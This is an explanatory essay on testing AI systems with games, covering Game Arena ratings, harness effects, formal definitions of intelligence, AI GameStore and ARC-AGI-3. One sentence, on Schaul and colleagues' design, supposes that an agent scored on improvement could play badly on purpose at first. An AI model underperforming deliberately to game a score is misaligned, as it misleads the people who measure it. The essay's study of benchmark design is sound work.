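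It is unclear why Carbon failed. It used about 46,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per turn in dots and boxes, more than twice as many as any other model. It may misunderstand the game, or it may have trouble producing a valid answer after so much reasoning. Reading transcripts of its games could distinguish a strategic weakness from a problem with the harness.

The combined scale also makes the models look closer together than they are in individual games. Carbon's overall rating is 346 points above the lowest-ranked model's, but the best and worst chess ratings are 1,648 points apart. The overall gap is smaller partly because models that do well in one game do less well in another, so some of their advantages cancel.

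Plomecka and colleagues tried to describe these differences by skill. They asked 15 AI researchers to rate, from 0 to 5, how much each game demands each of six abilities. Chess got 4.9 for planning, poker 4.9 for reasoning about hidden information, and the word game 4.6 for language. They then profiled each model by its results in the games that demand each ability most.

The ratings describe what the researchers think the games require, not how the models play. Only three people rated Lines of Action and the coin game. Four in a row has nearly the same profile as dots and boxes, with high scores for planning, tactics and spatial reasoning and low scores for everything else. Carbon came first in one and last in the other, so its ability at these games can't depend only on the skills in the profile. This supports Volz and Naujoks's point that games do not map clearly to single abilities.

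Direct matches more reliably show differences that an overall rating doesn't show. In the first release of the ranking, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were less than four points apart, but each was stronger in different games. Opus 5 won 54 games against Sol and lost 13 across checkers, four in a row, dots and boxes, and Lines of Action. Sol won all eight of their chess games and won at poker by 118 matches to 82.

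The order at the top is fairly robust. Carbon, Argon, Fable 5.2 and Astra remain the top four if any single game is left out, and six other ways of combining the games each keep at least four of the top five models. Employees of Google DeepMind and Kaggle produced the ranking, and Google's models hold the first two places. The moves decide who wins each match, so these employees have little room to influence individual results, but their choice of games and harness could favour some models. The ranking includes no human players, so Carbon's chess rating can't be compared with a person's.

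All ten games are turn-based and the models choose the moves themselves, so Game Arena requires neither fast reactions nor long programs. This makes it closer to a test of strategic choice than either StarCraft test. It is less informative about planning over a long game with hundreds of small decisions, which gave the Brood War agents so much trouble.

### The same model in a new harness

In September 2026 Game Arena replaced the harness for eight of its first 23 models and replayed their matches. All eight ratings rose, by between 21 points (Grok 4.3) and 101 points (Claude Opus 4.6). The other 15 models kept the same harness, and their ratings moved by between −27 and +19 points as new opponents joined. Grok's gain could therefore be due to the change in opponents, but most of the other gains are too large for that.

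The 101-point gain is larger than the 63-point gap between the top two models. It moved Opus 4.6 from 21st to 13th among the original 23, although the model had not changed. Anyone who judged the model's strategic ability by its first ranking would have considerably underestimated it.

StarSkirmish also changed its harness, but the effect is less clear. In McPheeters's *StarSkirmish Bench* (2026), published three weeks before version 0.2, every model used the same neutral harness, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were nearly tied for first place. In version 0.2, each company's models ran in that company's own coding agent, and Astra was well ahead of Opus 5.5. But McPheeters also raised the effort setting, added an opponent and replaced Elo ratings with win rates against a fixed set of opponents, so the change of harness may not explain Astra's lead.

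Which harness is fairer depends on what the test is for. To find out which product plays best, it makes sense to run each model in its company's own coding agent, as Brood War Bench and the newer StarSkirmish do. To compare the models themselves, researchers need to use the same harness for all of them, though even a shared harness may suit some models better than others. Running each model in several harnesses would show whether a lead like Carbon's depends on the harness.

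## Games the player has never seen

Language models train on a lot of writing about chess, poker and StarCraft, so their results in these games reflect both what they can work out and what they already know. Some researchers test players on unfamiliar games instead. In one test, ARC-AGI-3, the best models scored under 1 percent in March 2026. By November the leading models scored between 70 and 100 percent, depending on the model and the harness. They clearly became much better at working out new games of this kind, though it is less clear how much of the gain came from a general ability to learn and how much from preparation for the format.

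### How developers can buy skill

A person who plays chess very well is probably intelligent. Nobody is born knowing chess, so the player must have learned it with abilities that also work elsewhere. Chollet argued in 2019 that this inference fails for machines, because developers can give a machine skill at a single game without those abilities, either by building in knowledge, as Deep Blue's programmers did, or by adding training data.

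His example is a program that stores the right action for a huge number of situations. In a new situation, it copies the action stored for the most similar one. With unlimited data it could play any video game well, but the extra data would never make it better at anything else.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. In simplified form, each task contributes

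$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

and the full measure averages this over many tasks. Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contains before it starts. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while practising. Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is how far the solution has to go beyond what was enough during practice.

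Suppose two players learn a new game and both reach a skill of 0.8. The difficulty is 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.2. Player A needs 50 practice games and player B needs 300. If each game provides 0.006 units of relevant information, A's experience is 0.3 and B's is 1.8. (Experience can exceed 1 because information counts again when a player fails to absorb it the first time.) A's score is (0.8 × 0.5)/(0.2 + 0.3), or 0.8, and B's is (0.8 × 0.5)/(0.2 + 1.8), or 0.2. A rating based on their games after practice would be the same for both.

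Now suppose that B's programmers build in much of the strategy, which raises its priors to 0.7, and B needs only 50 games. Its score is 0.4/1.0, or 0.4, still half of A's. Even this score is too high, because the built-in knowledge would also make the task less difficult by Chollet's definition.

By this standard, a test of AlphaZero should measure the training algorithm, not the Go-playing network it produces. The algorithm scores lower because it used 21 million games to train that network.

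*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) objects that the everyday idea of intelligence is too broad to reduce to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. Chollet allows that other definitions may be valid. A more practical problem is that his exact formula relies on the length of the shortest possible program for each task, which nobody can calculate in general. He recommends comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge and counting how much practice each one needs. This is hard to do for language models because outsiders rarely know what their training included.

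Chollet also suggests a way to turn existing games into better tests. An independent referee would create variants of a game that the program's developers had never seen, then measure how much practice the program needed to learn each one. A Dota 2 program might have to learn League of Legends or, as a weaker test, some new heroes. OpenAI Five's training with extra heroes resembled the weaker test, and after several weeks the program still played the new heroes below professional level. Chollet notes that a strong human player can do well with a new hero on the first try.

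### A sum over every possible environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had proposed a different formal definition, based on how well an agent achieves goals in a wide range of environments. They write the intelligence of an agent $\pi$ as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\mu$ is an environment, such as a game, a puzzle or another task that gives rewards. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself.

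Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. One that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits about one in a million. Some weighting of this kind is necessary because the set of environments is infinite. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they consider a preference for simple explanations part of intelligence. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10 next, although a more complicated formula also fits and gives 58.

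Deep Blue gets a very low score under this definition because chess is a small part of the sum and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude agent that only remembers which actions brought rewards would score higher. Legg and Hutter add that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would need reprogramming. Marcus later made a similar point about AlphaGo Zero.

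No computer can calculate $\Upsilon$. Finding $K$ for an environment requires showing that no shorter program describes it, but some of the shorter programs may run forever, and no general method can tell which will eventually stop. The formula also ignores thinking time, so an agent that needed a billion years for each move would score the same as one that made identical moves in a second each.

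*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) identifies two further problems. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but the score depends almost entirely on the few below that. The score also depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. Legg and Hutter expect this effect to be small for reasonable languages, but if a change of language shortened one game's description by 20 bits relative to the others, that game's relative weight would increase about a millionfold.

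### Drawing games from a language

In *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber proposed a version that researchers could run. They replaced the set of all environments with games written in a game description language, a compact code for stating rules. An interpreter turns each valid piece of text into a playable game. A tester can then draw games at random, let the agent play them and average the results. The estimate becomes more accurate with more games, and the tester can stop at any time.

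They also replace Kolmogorov complexity with something computable:

$$K(\mu) = l(\mu) + \log \tau(\mu)$$

where $l$ is the length of the game's description as written, which need not be the shortest possible, and $\tau$ is the time a computer needs to run the game. If the logarithm is to base 2, a game that takes eight times as long to run counts as three bits more complex, so the tester draws it one eighth as often.

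Each agent gets a limited amount of time for each game. It starts with practice and decides when to switch to a scored phase, after which it cannot switch back. Schaul and colleagues chose this design because an agent scored on improvement could play badly on purpose at first, while one scored on every attempt might avoid the experiments it needed to learn.

The language used to describe the games largely determines what the test measures. The one used in Stanford's General Game Playing Competition needs two pages to define tic-tac-toe, while Ludi needs six lines but covers only certain board games. A random draw would also produce many games that are trivial or impossible. As Schaul and colleagues point out, these wouldn't affect the ranking, since all reasonable agents would get the same result on them. But if most of the games were like this, the test would need an enormous sample to tell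 two good agents apart.

### A hundred games from the app charts

Games that people already enjoy avoid this problem because their designers made them learnable and interesting. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GAMESTORE*, argue that the best test of human-like general intelligence would cover every game people could invent for one another. They published a first sample of 100 games in February 2026.

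Ying and colleagues started with about 7,500 entries from Apple's App Store charts in 15 countries, along with popular independent games from the Steam store. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model then helped select those that would work as short, scored browser games and required no specialist knowledge. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote a new version of each. After automatic tests, one of the researchers played the game and asked for corrections, usually four or five times. Each game took about half an hour to make. The researchers released 10 percent of the games and kept the rest private so that developers could not train on them.

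In the experiment, 106 people each played ten of the games once, for two minutes per game. Seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, played all 100 games three times. The models' harness paused the game every second, gave the model recent screenshots and the notes it had written, and prompted it for the next second's actions.

The best model's overall score was 8.5 percent of the human median. According to the abstract, the best models scored under 10 percent of the human average on most games, but the detailed results are a little less one-sided. The models scored below 1 percent of the human median on 30 to 40 percent of the games. They reached 10 to 30 percent on most of the others and beat the median person on a few easy ones.

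The overall figure is low partly because Ying and colleagues used a geometric mean, which very low scores pull down sharply. If a model scored 30 percent on two thirds of the games and the minimum of 1 percent on the rest, its geometric mean would be about 10 percent, while its ordinary average would be about 20 percent. People were far ahead by either method.

Slow reactions probably don't explain the gap. The models took at least 12 times as long as people, but the game paused for them, and they did about as badly in games that required little timing as in the others. They had the most trouble with games that Ying and colleagues had rated as requiring a lot of memory, planning and working out how the game behaves.

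Two minutes of play measures how quickly someone picks up a game, but not how well they would learn it over several hours. People also bring years of experience with similar games, and some participants may have played the originals. All seven models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

### No instructions and no stated goal

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, removed most of this prior knowledge from its own games. Its earlier ARC tests were static puzzles in which the player works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of turn-based games that the foundation made in its own studio. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or, in some games, click on a cell. A model is told only that it is playing a game and should win.

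The player therefore has to discover what each action does, which objects matter and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols such as keys. Each has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The foundation has published 25 games as a demonstration. It tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games and keeps another 55 for a competition.

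It hired members of the public to try every game and kept only those that at least two out of ten people completed. Its statement that people can solve 100 percent of the games means that each game met this threshold, not that a typical person could finish them all.

The score for a level compares the number of actions the model used, $a$, with a human baseline, $h$:

$$S = \min\!\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

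The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. A model that uses twice as many actions gets 25 percent. The maximum for a level is 115 percent, according to the foundation's text and *VISTA* (2026), a later paper that uses the test, although the foundation's printed formula applies the cap before squaring. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so using very few actions on easy levels doesn't make up for failing hard ones.

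In a six-level game the weights add up to 21. A model that matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions as they do on the fourth and completes no further levels scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/21, or 33 percent. A model that completes only the first level, and takes three times as many actions as people do, scores 0.5 percent. The best result at release, by Claude Opus 4.6, was also 0.5 percent, so the low scores of March 2026 were consistent with some success on the introductory levels.

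### From 0.5 to 100 percent

ARC Prize lists scores of 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 in early July 2026 and 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5 two weeks later. Since September, ARC Prize has tested leading models in two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness uses the developer's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long conversations.

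| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard results for November come from two posts by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the second of which quotes ARC Prize.

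ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored at least 96.7 percent in the adapted harness at every reasoning setting, while its scores in the standard harness ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent. Both harnesses showed it the same games, so it could evidently work them out, but the standard harness also tested how well it could write notes to itself. People remember their own reasoning as they play, so the adapted harness is the closer match to the human test. This reading fits the data better than the one in the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which treats the gap between the scores as a reason to discount the higher one.

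In the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. This result contradicted ARC Prize's expectation that models would need far more exploration than people even when they could finish a game.

Counting actions favours a player that thinks for a long time before each one. The human testers earned $5 for each game they completed and nothing extra for saving moves, so they had an incentive to try things out quickly. The 99.9 percent run cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per attempt. The result therefore shows that the model needs little experience of a new game, but not that it learns cheaply.

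### General learning or preparation

The action count also leaves out what happened before the test. In Chollet's formula, a model that had trained on thousands of similar games would have high priors, so its efficiency during the test would be less impressive. The foundation calls such training domain-specific overfitting. A developer could have a model invent games in the same style, practise them and keep whatever worked, without seeing a private game.

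The foundation believes that something similar happened with its earlier puzzles, whether or not developers intended it. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to the colours used in ARC puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test. The model must have seen a lot of ARC material in training.

Scores on the two kinds of test also suggest that specific training matters. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 83.9 and 81.7 percent on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, but 72.4 and 2.6 percent on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Skill at finding rules in static grids evidently isn't enough for the games. Sonnet may have practiced on similar games. It may also have had more training on other long tasks, such as programming, where a model has to try things and learn from the results. The harness could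 also explain some of the difference.

There is good evidence that the scores don't come from the simplest forms of preparation. They come from unpublished games that the foundation deliberately made unlike the public ones, so a model can't have memorised solutions from the demonstration set. Hand-written strategies also transfer poorly. A harness that Duke University researchers built around three public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one other game but left it at 0 on another. A near-perfect average over 55 games would be hard to reach with tricks that work on only some of them.

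The most likely explanation is that the models became better at exploring and planning in general and that some developers also trained them on games of this type. The public evidence doesn't show how much each contributed. GPT-6 Astra played StarCraft like a beginner in the same month it scored 99.9 percent on these games, so its gains had not carried over to every kind of game, although slow thinking is also a handicap in StarCraft. ARC Prize does not claim that the model has human-level general intelligence, because the games are predictable and have fixed goals.

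Most outside researchers can't use the private games to investigate this because the foundation does not release them for general academic use. *Schema* (2026), like *VISTA*, therefore uses the 25 public games. Scores on those games are weak evidence of learning, since the foundation has shown that a program can get 100 percent on them by replaying human moves.

The semi-private games could have leaked, because they pass through the developers' servers. Testing the same models on the 55 competition games would show whether they had. It wouldn't rule out training on similar games, because the same studio made both sets to the same design. A developer could test whether such training raises scores by comparing two copies of a model, one trained with similar games and one without.

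Outsiders could run the newest models on AI GameStore's private games, which look and play quite differently from those in ARC-AGI-3. If a model that does well on ARC-AGI-3 still scored around 10 percent of the human median on these games, preparation for the ARC-AGI-3 format would become the more likely explanation for its success. Researchers could also let people practice on the public ARC-AGI-3 games for several hours and then test them on private ones. If people needed far fewer actions after practicing, familiarity with the format would probably explain much of the models' lead over first-time players.
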